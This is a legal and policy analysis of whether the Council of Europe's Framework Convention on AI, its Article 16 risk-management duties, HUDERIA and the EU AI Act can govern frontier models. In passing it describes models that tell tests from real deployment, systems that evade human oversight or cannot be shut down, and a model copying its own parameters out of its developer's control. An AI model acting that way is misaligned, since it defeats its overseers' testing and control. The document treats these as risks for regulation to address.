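# Can the Council of Europe's human-rights treaty on AI address frontier models and catastrophic risks?

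## What is the convention, and what does it require?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that commits states to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in its field (*Framework Convention Marks Two Years*, 2026). The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. It was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states, 27 of which are also in the EU, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025). Rotenberg runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy and took part in drafting the convention. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights oversees.

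Governments wrote the AI convention to protect rights, but much of the current worry about AI is that people could lose control of the most capable models, or that these models could damage whole societies or help someone build weapons. The European Parliament has called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security and societal implications. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, according to *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* in The Brussels Times. The convention is already a binding treaty on AI, and the EU has ratified it. If it covers the extreme risks, or states could extend it to cover them, they would not have to start a negotiation from nothing. Otherwise, its existence may lead people to believe that these risks are covered when they are not.

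The drafters knew of the concern about frontier AI. In the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), they listed the Bletchley Declaration among the statements that inspired the negotiations. Governments issued that declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, warning of particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI. But the drafters' own examples of serious dangers were discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democratic processes and human dignity, and repression by states. They added that AI would bring human-rights challenges that nobody could yet foresee, which leaves some room to argue that the treaty covers frontier risks too.

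### Frontier models and the risks in question

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that companies build into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that counted as frontier when the convention opened for signature may no longer count as frontier two years later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the scientific evidence on the risks of such systems, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or reverse. The report classes it as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. Weapons uplift is help from a model that makes someone more able to build or use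 biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It falls under malicious use, where the report covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks at length. Systemic harm is harm to institutions or to society as a whole, beyond identifiable victims. It roughly corresponds to the report's third category, which includes risks to labour markets and human autonomy. The term "systemic harm" avoids confusion with "systemic risk", which has its own legal meaning in the EU AI Act.

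A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Some cases of humans losing control of an AI system would qualify, as would some cases of AI helping people develop or use weapons. Mass unemployment would be a systemic harm but not necessarily a catastrophe in this sense, and most criminal uses of AI are neither systemic harms nor catastrophes.

The evidence of risk is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that the models would help. For cyberattacks, companies' security analyses indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their operations. Bengio and colleagues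 also found that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities, which matters for any treaty that relies on it.

The 2026 edition of the scientific survey of frontier risks leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered and which are central to the convention. The survey and the convention, the first binding AI treaty, therefore deal largely with different subjects, though both address manipulation and human autonomy.

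### A framework treaty and its parts

A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves states wide discretion over how to carry them out. In its December 2020 feasibility study, CAHAI, the Council of Europe expert committee that studied the options, found that this form had three advantages over a stricter treaty. It would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. In the preamble (Council of Europe, 2024), the signatories recognise the treaty's "framework character" and foresee further instruments on specific issues.

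The treaty has 36 articles. The ones that carry its substance are these:

| Articles | Subject | What each Party must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object and purpose | Take measures that give effect to the treaty, in proportion to the severity and probability of harm |
| 4 | Human rights | Keep AI activities consistent with obligations to protect human rights |
| 5 | Democracy and the rule of law | Seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions; seek to protect public debate and free opinion |
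| 6–13 | Principles | Give effect to dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation |
| 14–15 | Remedies and safeguards | Give people whose rights an AI system affects the information and procedures they need to contest it |
| 16 | Risk management | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
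| 23–26 | Follow-up | Consult with the other Parties, report to them, co-operate, and set up independent oversight at home |

The convention defines AI systems broadly. Article 2, in wording taken from the OECD, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition has no threshold of size or capability, so it covers both a chatbot built on a frontier model and a small program that scores loan applicants. The convention's duties apply across a system's whole lifecycle, which the drafters understood as all activities from design to retirement. According to the Council of Europe, they chose this lifecycle approach partly so that the treaty could cover future risks as well as current ones.

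Article 3 limits the treaty's scope. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. It also lets Parties leave out activities that protect their national security and choose how to deal with private companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, says the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust but expects the exemptions to limit its effectiveness.

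The strength of the verbs varies too. Articles 8 and 9, on transparency and accountability, require Parties to have measures "to ensure" a result, while Article 5 requires only measures that "seek to ensure" one. Article 12, on reliability, is arguably the principle closest to technical AI safety. It requires Parties to take measures, "as appropriate", to "promote" reliability, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. Article 13 is weaker still and only calls on Parties to enable supervised environments for developing and testing AI. The provisions an engineer worried about frontier models would turn to first are therefore among the weakest in the chapter.

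Articles 14 and 15 give an affected person information, a route to complain and procedural guarantees. These suit a job applicant rejected by a program, but they offer much less against a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, or one that would leave nobody able to complain.

The main follow-up body is the Conference of the Parties, made up of the states and organisations for which the treaty is in force. It can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, and it can consider amendments or additions. Each Party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference is not a court and cannot impose penalties. Article 29 requires Parties to settle disagreements about the treaty's meaning by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each Party must also have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources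 to do so.

### What "adopt or maintain measures" means

Most of the duties require each Party to "adopt or maintain measures" toward some end. The drafters explained that a Party may pass new rules or rely on rules it had before the treaty, and that either approach may be equally sufficient. The Council of Europe uses "measures" broadly, listing legislation, administrative measures, non-binding guidance, court decisions, and industry agreements that support self-regulation.

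Suppose two Parties host frontier developers. One passes a statute that requires them to test new models for weapons uplift. The other relies on its existing product-safety and criminal law and on the companies' published safety policies. Nothing in the formula itself puts the second Party in breach. A critic would have to show that its measures do not achieve what a particular article requires, and many of the articles require little that is specific. In Switzerland, for example, an advisory board discussed in February 2026 how to implement the convention, with a focus on voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026).

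Article 1, however, requires measures to vary with the severity and probability of adverse impacts. People who take catastrophic risk seriously can argue that extreme severity calls for strict measures even where the probability is low or unknown. This is a good argument, but each Party assesses severity and probability for itself, and the drafters left each to balance the competing interests.

Paragraph 13 of the explanatory report adds a further limit by stating that no provision of the convention "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The convention therefore cannot be read as the source of, say, a new human right to protection from dangerous AI. But the same paragraph refers to the legally binding obligations in Chapters II to VI, which include duties such as risk management.

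The convention does not mention pathogens. To apply Article 4 to a model that could help someone make one, a lawyer would have to show that a right already binding the state, most obviously the right to life, requires protection against this danger. If it does, Article 4 confirms that the duty applies to AI. Otherwise, Article 4 adds nothing, and the lawyer must turn to the risk-management duties. The answer may differ between countries because the convention applies each Party's own existing obligations. Norway, for example, has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, while Japan has not.

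According to its opening paragraphs, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. It can help readers understand the text but cannot override it. On this point, however, the text is consistent with the report. Article 4 refers to obligations "as enshrined in applicable international law and in its domestic law", and Article 1 ties the convention's purpose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 22 allows any Party to give wider protection than the convention requires.

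### Signed by many, in force for none

A signatory becomes a Party once it has consented to be bound by the treaty, usually by ratifying it, and the treaty is in force for it. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU, which signed in its own name. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

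Only the EU has ratified the convention, in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Article 30 requires five ratifications for the convention to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five, however many countries it represents, but not toward the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are therefore needed. The convention will then take effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. For example, a fifth ratification on 15 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May.

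Published accounts of the treaty's status often conflict. Rotenberg gave 37 signatories as of January 2025, a figure that counts the EU's 27 members individually; the Dutch Treaty Database had 11 entries at that date. The Council of Europe calls the EU the "first Party", which is premature if "Party" has its usual legal sense. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, mistakenly says that the United Kingdom, France and Norway have ratified the treaty and that it enters into force on 1 November 2025. The Dutch database shows only signatures for the United Kingdom and Norway, and does not list France as a signatory in its own right.

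Two years without entry into force does not prove that the convention has failed. The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985, yet Rotenberg counts 55 ratifications of it. Some governments are also still preparing to ratify the AI convention. Swiss ministries, for example, are due to finish a consultation draft by the end of 2026, according to Swissinfo, so Swiss ratification would come later.

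*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio about the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for the delay in ratification. One is the routine work involved, which can include a parliamentary vote, legal review and new domestic rules. The other is that entry into force would start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build shared expectations and limit governments' freedom to set their own AI policy. The second explanation is plausible, but the article quotes no government that gives it as a reason. The EU had an easier path because its existing AI Act lets it carry out most of what the convention requires.

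Jimoh calls the convention's current status "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. The Conference of the Parties does not exist yet, and no government has to report to it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This does little to constrain governments on frontier models, because a government that merely leaves a developer unregulated today can still regulate it after ratifying.

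## Can rules built around uses reach a general-purpose model?

A hospital that buys a program to rank patients for treatment knows what the program is for, whom it will affect and roughly how much harm a wrong answer would do. A developer that has just trained a frontier model knows much less, because the same model may be used to draft contracts, write software or answer questions about viruses. The convention's drafters mostly had cases like the hospital's in mind. Their text is hard to apply to frontier models because many of its rules focus on how people use an AI system, while a frontier model's worst dangers come from its capabilities.

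### Systems and models

Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as one that infers outputs from its input, for "explicit or implicit objectives". The drafters wanted to leave out simpler software that only executes rules written by people, and to keep the definition valid as the technology changed. Each Party may make the definition more precise in its own law but may not narrow it.

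The drafters borrowed the convention's definition of an AI system from the OECD, which distinguishes a system from a model. A model is the set of parameters that training produces, which stay fixed afterwards, and a system is the model plus the components people need to operate it. The convention defines only the system. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the difference matters legally because a duty attached to a model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to a system can fall on whoever builds a product on the model or uses that product.

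This objection is fairly weak for the convention, though. A file of parameters on a disk infers nothing, but once a developer loads it and types in a question, a machine is taking input and generating output. Developers do this constantly during training and testing. The words "implicit objectives" also mean that a system needs no declared purpose to qualify. So Article 2 probably covers a frontier model from the first time anyone runs it. A company that only publishes parameters for download could still argue that it has supplied a component and not a system.

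### The case that the treaty governs uses

A better objection is that the duties require Parties to examine the uses of AI systems rather than their capabilities. In paragraph 12 of the explanatory report, the Council of Europe states that the convention is not intended to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". Under paragraph 17, Parties are to fit their measures to the risk a system poses "within specific spheres, activities and contexts". The examples in paragraph 18 are all uses: welfare benefits, credit decisions, recruitment, criminal justice, immigration and asylum, policing, targeted advertising and the selection of online content.

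Article 16, on risk management, also focuses on uses. Its second paragraph directs Parties to consider the "context and intended use" of a system, and its fourth, on moratoria and bans, concerns "certain uses". No article sets a threshold of capability or computing power that would single out frontier models, as some other laws do. As Schwab and colleagues note, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

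Suppose a bank, a school and a travel agency each build an assistant on the same model, which can also give expert help with growing a pathogen. The bank checks its assistant for unfair lending, the school for breaches of privacy, and the travel agency for misleading advice. All three may do this competently without anyone examining the help with pathogens, because it isn't part of any assistant's intended use. The developer created that ability in training, and every product built on the model has it unless someone removes or blocks it.

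### What the twenty-jurisdiction study found

Schwab and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society studied how jurisdictions that host no frontier developer regulate general-purpose AI. Their draft working paper of August 2026 covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China because they host frontier developers.

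Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers collected official texts and used an eight-step test to decide whether each one concerned general-purpose AI. From those that passed, they extracted every provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibitions and related monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in one of these four areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

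A text could pass by defining general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass, such as generative AI. A text written in general terms could also pass if its provisions responded to risks specific to general-purpose models. A provision addressing either of two such risks, which the researchers call "brightlines", was enough. The first is loss of control, which they take to include systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down, that get around human oversight, or that repeatedly improve themselves. The second is a significant increase in anyone's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They chose these two because they regard both as inherent in advanced general capabilities and absent from narrow systems.

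Eight jurisdictions in the sample had negotiated or signed the convention, but Schwab and colleagues concluded that doing so gave none of them a duty directed at general-purpose AI. The convention's definition covers AI in general, neither brightline appears in its text, and Article 16 deals with AI systems in general, not with the capabilities of general-purpose models.

This describes the text accurately, but it doesn't show that the treaty excludes frontier models. The researchers didn't count general definitions of AI, even those that could cover general-purpose models, so a treaty that applied in full to frontier models without naming them or their distinctive risks would also have failed the test. They also left out court rulings, and therefore anything judges may derive from existing human-rights law. In the explanatory report's commentary on Article 15, the drafters come close to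 the first brightline by suggesting that human oversight should, where appropriate, include operational constraints that a system cannot override. But the commentary is not part of the treaty text, and the drafters were writing about systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights.

The study's other results may matter more for the convention, because a Party can meet many of its duties by keeping the law it already has. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the sample are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Fewer than one in three provisions on risk assessment apply to a model before its release. Japan, which has signed the convention, has general AI instruments in all four areas but no binding law in any of them. Switzerland, also a signatory, has provisions only on prohibitions and monitoring, and does not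 define general-purpose AI. Because the drafters accepted non-binding measures as a way to carry out the treaty, both countries could ratify it and cite many of their existing measures as implementation. Schwab and colleagues caution that their sample is not representative and that they coded what texts require, not what happens in practice.

### The reply: building a model is a covered activity

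The convention's main duties attach to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems. The drafters' examples in paragraph 15 include "model building and/or fine-tuning existing models for specific tasks", and they meant to cover such activities "no matter which actor is involved". On this reading, a company that trains a frontier model is already doing something the convention covers, unless an exemption applies. This is consistent with paragraph 12, because a treaty can decline to regulate a technology as such and still govern what people do when they make it. The drafters also wrote, in their comments on Article 13, that certain risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage". Parties could not address those risks effectively if they had to wait for a specific use before acting.

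Article 1(2) also supports a wide reading, though less than its wording suggests. It allows "specific or horizontal measures that apply irrespective of the type of technology used". The drafters' examples of horizontal measures are non-discrimination and data-protection laws, which are not specific to AI. A Party could also count a law against helping anyone make a biological weapon, whatever the tool. But the same clause lets a government answer a question about frontier models by citing general legislation that doesn't mention them.

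The commentary on Articles 8 and 16 leaves room for rules on general-purpose models. Paragraph 107 allows Parties to create categories of risk by regulation and to concentrate on "certain pre-defined categories" of AI systems. Nothing in it prevents a Party from defining a category by computing power or capability test results. Paragraph 63 lists "continuous monitoring of current developing capabilities" among the possible forms of oversight. The preamble adds that the convention should encourage Parties to consider wider risks, including risks to human health.

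These passages leave Parties wide discretion. A Party may regulate frontier models by capability and present those rules as its implementation of the convention. It may instead regulate only by use, in which case a critic would have to show that its rules fall short of a particular requirement in Article 16.

### Taking a frontier model through Article 16

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model and plans to offer it to the public as a chatbot and to other businesses as a component. The company has not settled on a specific use. Its tests suggest that the model gives some help to people who want to grow dangerous pathogens, though nobody knows how much. To consider Article 16 alone, assume that the convention is in force, that the company's home state is a Party and applies the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and that no exemption applies.

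Article 16(1) requires the Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating "risks posed by artificial intelligence systems", by considering actual and potential impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must be capable of dealing with this model's risks. The Party may pass a law on frontier models, give a regulator the task, or require the company to do the assessment. Article 16(1) does not require the government to examine the model itself. Nor does it require anyone to measure the model's capabilities for their own sake, since the assessment concerns effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An epidemic would affect people's enjoyment of the right to life, so the pathogen risk is at least relevant.

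Article 16(2) then sets out what those measures must contain. They must be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", and meet seven further requirements:

| Article 16(2) | The Party's measures must | They may | Article 16 does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Take due account of context and intended use | Make the company list foreseeable uses and misuses | A set method for a model with no particular use |
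| (b) | Take due account of the severity and probability of potential impacts | Also weigh how long harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it | A level of risk at which the company must not release the model |
| (c) | Consider, where appropriate, the views of people with a stake, especially those whose rights the system may affect | Bring in outside technical experts and civil society | Anyone's consent to the release |
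| (d) | Apply repeatedly throughout the lifecycle | Set review dates, or call for a review after a jump in capability | Any fixed interval |
| (e) | Include monitoring for risks and adverse impacts | Track the model's developing capabilities | Reports of serious incidents to an authority |
| (f) | Include documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | Make the company report adverse impacts publicly | Publication |
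| (g) | Require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant modification | Give independent auditors access | Particular tests, a pass mark or an outside tester |

Although (a) refers to intended use, a Party can take due account of that use and still assess others. Article 16(1) does not restrict assessment to intended use. A Party could also describe this model's intended use as helping anyone with almost any request, which would bring questions about pathogens into the context it must consider.

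Requirement (g) is probably the most important for this model, and the words "where appropriate" leave much of the decision to the Party. But the Party must also graduate its measures and take account of severity. A government that required tests of a recruitment program, but not of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, would struggle to explain how it had met those duties. It could reply that the probability of an epidemic is very low or unknown, and the treaty does not specify how much weight that reply deserves.

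Under (g), a model could need testing again after its release if it is "significantly modified". If another company fine-tunes it on virology papers, or the developer connects it to laboratory equipment, a regulator could reasonably call the result a significant modification. The convention does not define the phrase, so each Party would have to decide what counts.

Article 16(3) requires each Party to have measures that "seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are "adequately addressed", and the lessons should feed back into its risk management. If the released model did help an attacker, the Party would need some way to respond. It may give a regulator the power to order the model's withdrawal, but Article 16(3) does not require it to. A Party whose reasonable measures failed would have a good argument that it had complied, because the duty is only to seek that result.

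Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess whether "certain uses" of AI call for a moratorium, a ban or some other response, but only where the Party itself considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe advises Parties to consider a ban only for a use that poses an unacceptable risk, and suggests first examining whether another measure could reduce that risk. A ban or moratorium should include a procedure for reviewing and possibly lifting it, for example once better safeguards exist. The drafters also stress public consultation.

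If the Party decided that using the model in the example to develop pathogens as weapons is incompatible with human rights, it would have to assess whether to ban that use. It would not have to impose the ban, and Article 16(4) does not oblige it even to consider pausing training or banning the model's release. Reading "use" to include offering a model to the public would be strained, because the drafters list supplying a system and putting it into operation as separate activities, and they chose the narrower word here. A Party may still ban a model outright under its own law, since Article 22 permits wider protection.

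A ban on a use also does little against this danger, because the person it addresses is planning a crime that most states presumably prohibit already. Schwab and colleagues distinguish bans on uses, which require the authorities to police people's conduct, from bans on capabilities, which imply evaluating the system beforehand. A rule barring companies from releasing a model that can give expert help with pathogens would be a capability ban, and someone would have to test the model before the rule could work. In the twenty jurisdictions, bans on uses outnumber bans on capabilities by nearly four to one.

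### How HUDERIA grades risk

Article 16 requires Parties to assess risks but does not specify a method. The Council of Europe has published one, called HUDERIA, for assessing the impacts of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the first set of detailed resources a year later. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the method is voluntary and should not be used to interpret the convention. Parties may adapt it or not use it at all, as long as they meet the requirements of Article 16.

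Assessors first describe the system's purpose, the contexts in which people will use it, and the groups it may affect. They then look for risk factors in its application, design and deployment, and list the possible harms. They judge each harm by its probability and its severity, which combines scale (how serious the harm would be), scope (how many people it would affect and for how long) and reversibility (how far those people could be restored to their earlier position). At the triage stage, they screen out minor systems and ask whether the others should be built or deployed at all. If they continue, they can consult affected people, assess the harms in more depth and draw up a plan to reduce them, which they revisit as the system or its surroundings change.

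The Council of Europe prescribes no formula for combining the four variables, and for a frontier model the choice of formula may determine which risks rank highest. Suppose a team scores each variable from 1 to 4, averages the first three into a severity score and multiplies that by probability. Help with a pathogen might score 4 for severity and 1 for probability, giving 4. A biased recruitment program might score 2 for severity and 4 for probability, giving 8, so it would rank as the greater risk. A second team might instead put any irreversible harm to a very large number of people at the top of the list, which would reverse the ranking. These scores are invented, but HUDERIA allows both procedures.

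The difficulty with a model that has no defined context starts earlier, when the assessor describes its purpose and setting. The guidance's examples are a surgical robot, a civil service recruitment tool and a bank's system for predicting default. For each of these, the assessor can name the people affected and estimate how often things will go wrong. The developer of a frontier model would have to answer the same questions for thousands of settings, most of them unknown to it, or give answers too general to help much in choosing safeguards.

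Some parts of HUDERIA do suit a general-purpose model. The triage includes a question about misuse, including use "beyond its intended purpose", and assessors must examine the model's design as well as its setting. One of the resources includes a question about whether a system performs a high-impact function, whatever the sector. Another set of questions covers the combined effect of many similar systems. A developer could therefore assess its model through a few dangerous scenarios, such as one involving pathogens, and leave ordinary uses to its customers. The hospital would assess its own patient-ranking program and would not have to assess the pathogen scenario.

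That division of labour works only if someone assigns the dangerous scenarios to the developer. The Council's committee on new digital technologies has been drafting a part of HUDERIA on roles and responsibilities during an AI project. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), the committee discussed this part in April and wanted a text ready for adoption at its next plenary meeting, scheduled for 21–23 October 2026.

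## Does the convention bind the companies that build frontier models?

The convention places duties only on the states and organisations that become Parties. OpenAI and Google cannot sign it, and nobody can sue them for breaching it. A government can order a developer to test whether its model could help with pathogens or pose other dangers, but the convention itself does not require developers to do this. It affects a company only through the laws, contracts and regulators of a government that has joined. The effect on a particular developer therefore depends on which government that is and what it has promised to do about private companies.

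### One standard for the state, another for companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party "shall apply this Convention" to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), each Party must "address risks and impacts" from all other private AI activity in line with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do this either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain nearly all the substantive duties, to private companies as well, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. According to the treaty text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), it may amend that declaration at any time.

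*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, traces this arrangement to conflicting political pressures. It cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities and their contractors. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the final text, which applies the full duty to public authorities and their contractors and lets each Party decide how to handle other private actors.

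Article 3(1)(a) may still matter for frontier models, because governments buy them. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the article covers private companies that work under contract with a public authority or provide public services. If a health ministry buys a chatbot built on a frontier model to answer patients' questions, the Party must apply the whole convention to that service, whatever it has declared about companies in general. Article 3(1)(a) does not clearly cover the model's original training, because the developer probably trained it months earlier for the whole market and not on anyone's behalf. The ministry could still insist on seeing safety test results before buying.

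For everyone else, paragraph 29 of the explanatory report matters most. The drafters wrote that a Party must adopt or maintain measures to address a risk, not merely acknowledge it. They added that this does not necessarily require new legislation, and that Parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures". Because the paragraph names these two kinds, Babická and Giacomin slightly overstate the problem when they object that neither the treaty nor the report clarifies what "other appropriate measures" can be. But the paragraph does not indicate how demanding a voluntary scheme must be, how many companies must join it, or what should happen when one leaves.

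The two options differ less than they first appear to, because a Party may also use non-binding measures to carry out many of the duties in Chapters II to VI. But applying those chapters gives critics specific duties to check, such as the qualified testing requirement in Article 16 and the complaints route in Article 14. A government that relied entirely on companies' promises would find it hard to show that it required anything. Under the other option, critics have little to cite beyond the words "address" and "appropriate".

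Neither option allows a Party to reduce its existing international human-rights obligations. Each Party must also report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about private companies, so a government that chose voluntary measures would at least have to describe them.

### What governments have declared

When Norway signed in September 2024, it chose to apply Chapters II to VI "to activities of private actors", with no exception for any industry or size of company. It made this commitment in a declaration to the Council of Europe, but it has not yet ratified the convention, so for now the declaration only states how Norway will act once it is a Party. Even after ratification, Norwegian companies will be bound by Norwegian law, not directly by the convention, because those chapters place their duties on "each Party".

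Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration repeats the treaty's wording and does not specify a law, regulator or code of conduct. The drafters wanted these declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency, but this one leaves unclear whether a Ukrainian developer should expect a statute or a voluntary pledge.

Most signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, made no declaration when they signed and can wait until they ratify to make one. Bosnia and Herzegovina also signed without one, in December 2025. It ratified the convention on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), so its declaration was due that day. It was the second signatory to ratify, after the EU, and the first Council of Europe member state to do so. The convention now needs three more ratifications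 to enter into force, at least two of them from member states.

Babická and Giacomin urge other signatories to follow Norway. The drafters expected Parties that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolved. This is only an expectation, however. Parties may amend their declarations, and nothing in Article 3(1) expressly stops a Party from applying Chapters II to VI to companies at first and switching to voluntary measures later.

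### The EU's declaration and the AI Act

The EU's declaration is the most important so far, because it relies on a law that places specific duties on frontier developers. When it ratified the convention in May 2026, the EU declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It would do this "through the implementation of" the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI, although other EU law may contribute.

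The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the Act and other relevant EU law. This Council, in which ministers from EU member states adopt laws, is separate from the Council of Europe. It also decided that only the EU should become a Party. France and Germany are therefore not Parties themselves, but the EU's founding treaties bind member states to its international agreements.

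Most of the AI Act regulates AI systems by how they are used. It bans some uses and sets strict rules for others, such as recruitment. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the products companies build on them. The risk may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the definition covers more than human rights.

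Models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations fall into this category by default. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing one.

Article 55 of the Act gives the developer four tasks. It must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. Article 16 of the convention contains much looser versions of the first two tasks, but the convention does not firmly require the other two.

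The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after independent experts had drafted it. The code names four systemic risks that every developer following its safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The first three are among the frontier risks that the convention's text never mentions. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies must tell the authorities within five days about a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. By August 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to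 sign. The Act still binds companies that don't sign the code, but they must show in some other way that they comply.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

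### Are the Act's duties now treaty duties?

The EU has arguably promised other countries that it will regulate frontier developers. Its declaration refers to the AI Act as a whole and makes no exception for the chapter on general-purpose models. Testing how much a model could help someone develop weapons is also a natural way to carry out Article 16 of the convention.

But the declaration refers to AI "systems", and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. The Council of the European Union's decision never mentions general-purpose models. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission's case for ratification, matches the convention with the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses. A government could read the declaration narrowly and argue that the EU promised to regulate finished products, and that its rules on the models inside them are separate.

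The narrow reading is not very convincing, because developers of frontier models generally sell chatbots, and a chatbot is a system as well as a product. Even on the wider reading, though, the Act's particular duties do not become part of the treaty. The EU has bound itself to Chapters II to VI and named the Act as its means of carrying them out.

The difference would matter if the EU changed the Act. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and if it raised it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, some models would drop out of the strictest category. That change alone would not breach the convention, which has no threshold. If the EU repealed the duties on risky models altogether, a critic could argue that it no longer had adequate measures under Article 16 for the most dangerous systems on its market. The EU might answer that its product-safety and liability laws were enough. The critic would have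 a better case than against a Party that had chosen "other appropriate measures", but no international court could decide the dispute under the convention. The EU could also amend its declaration.

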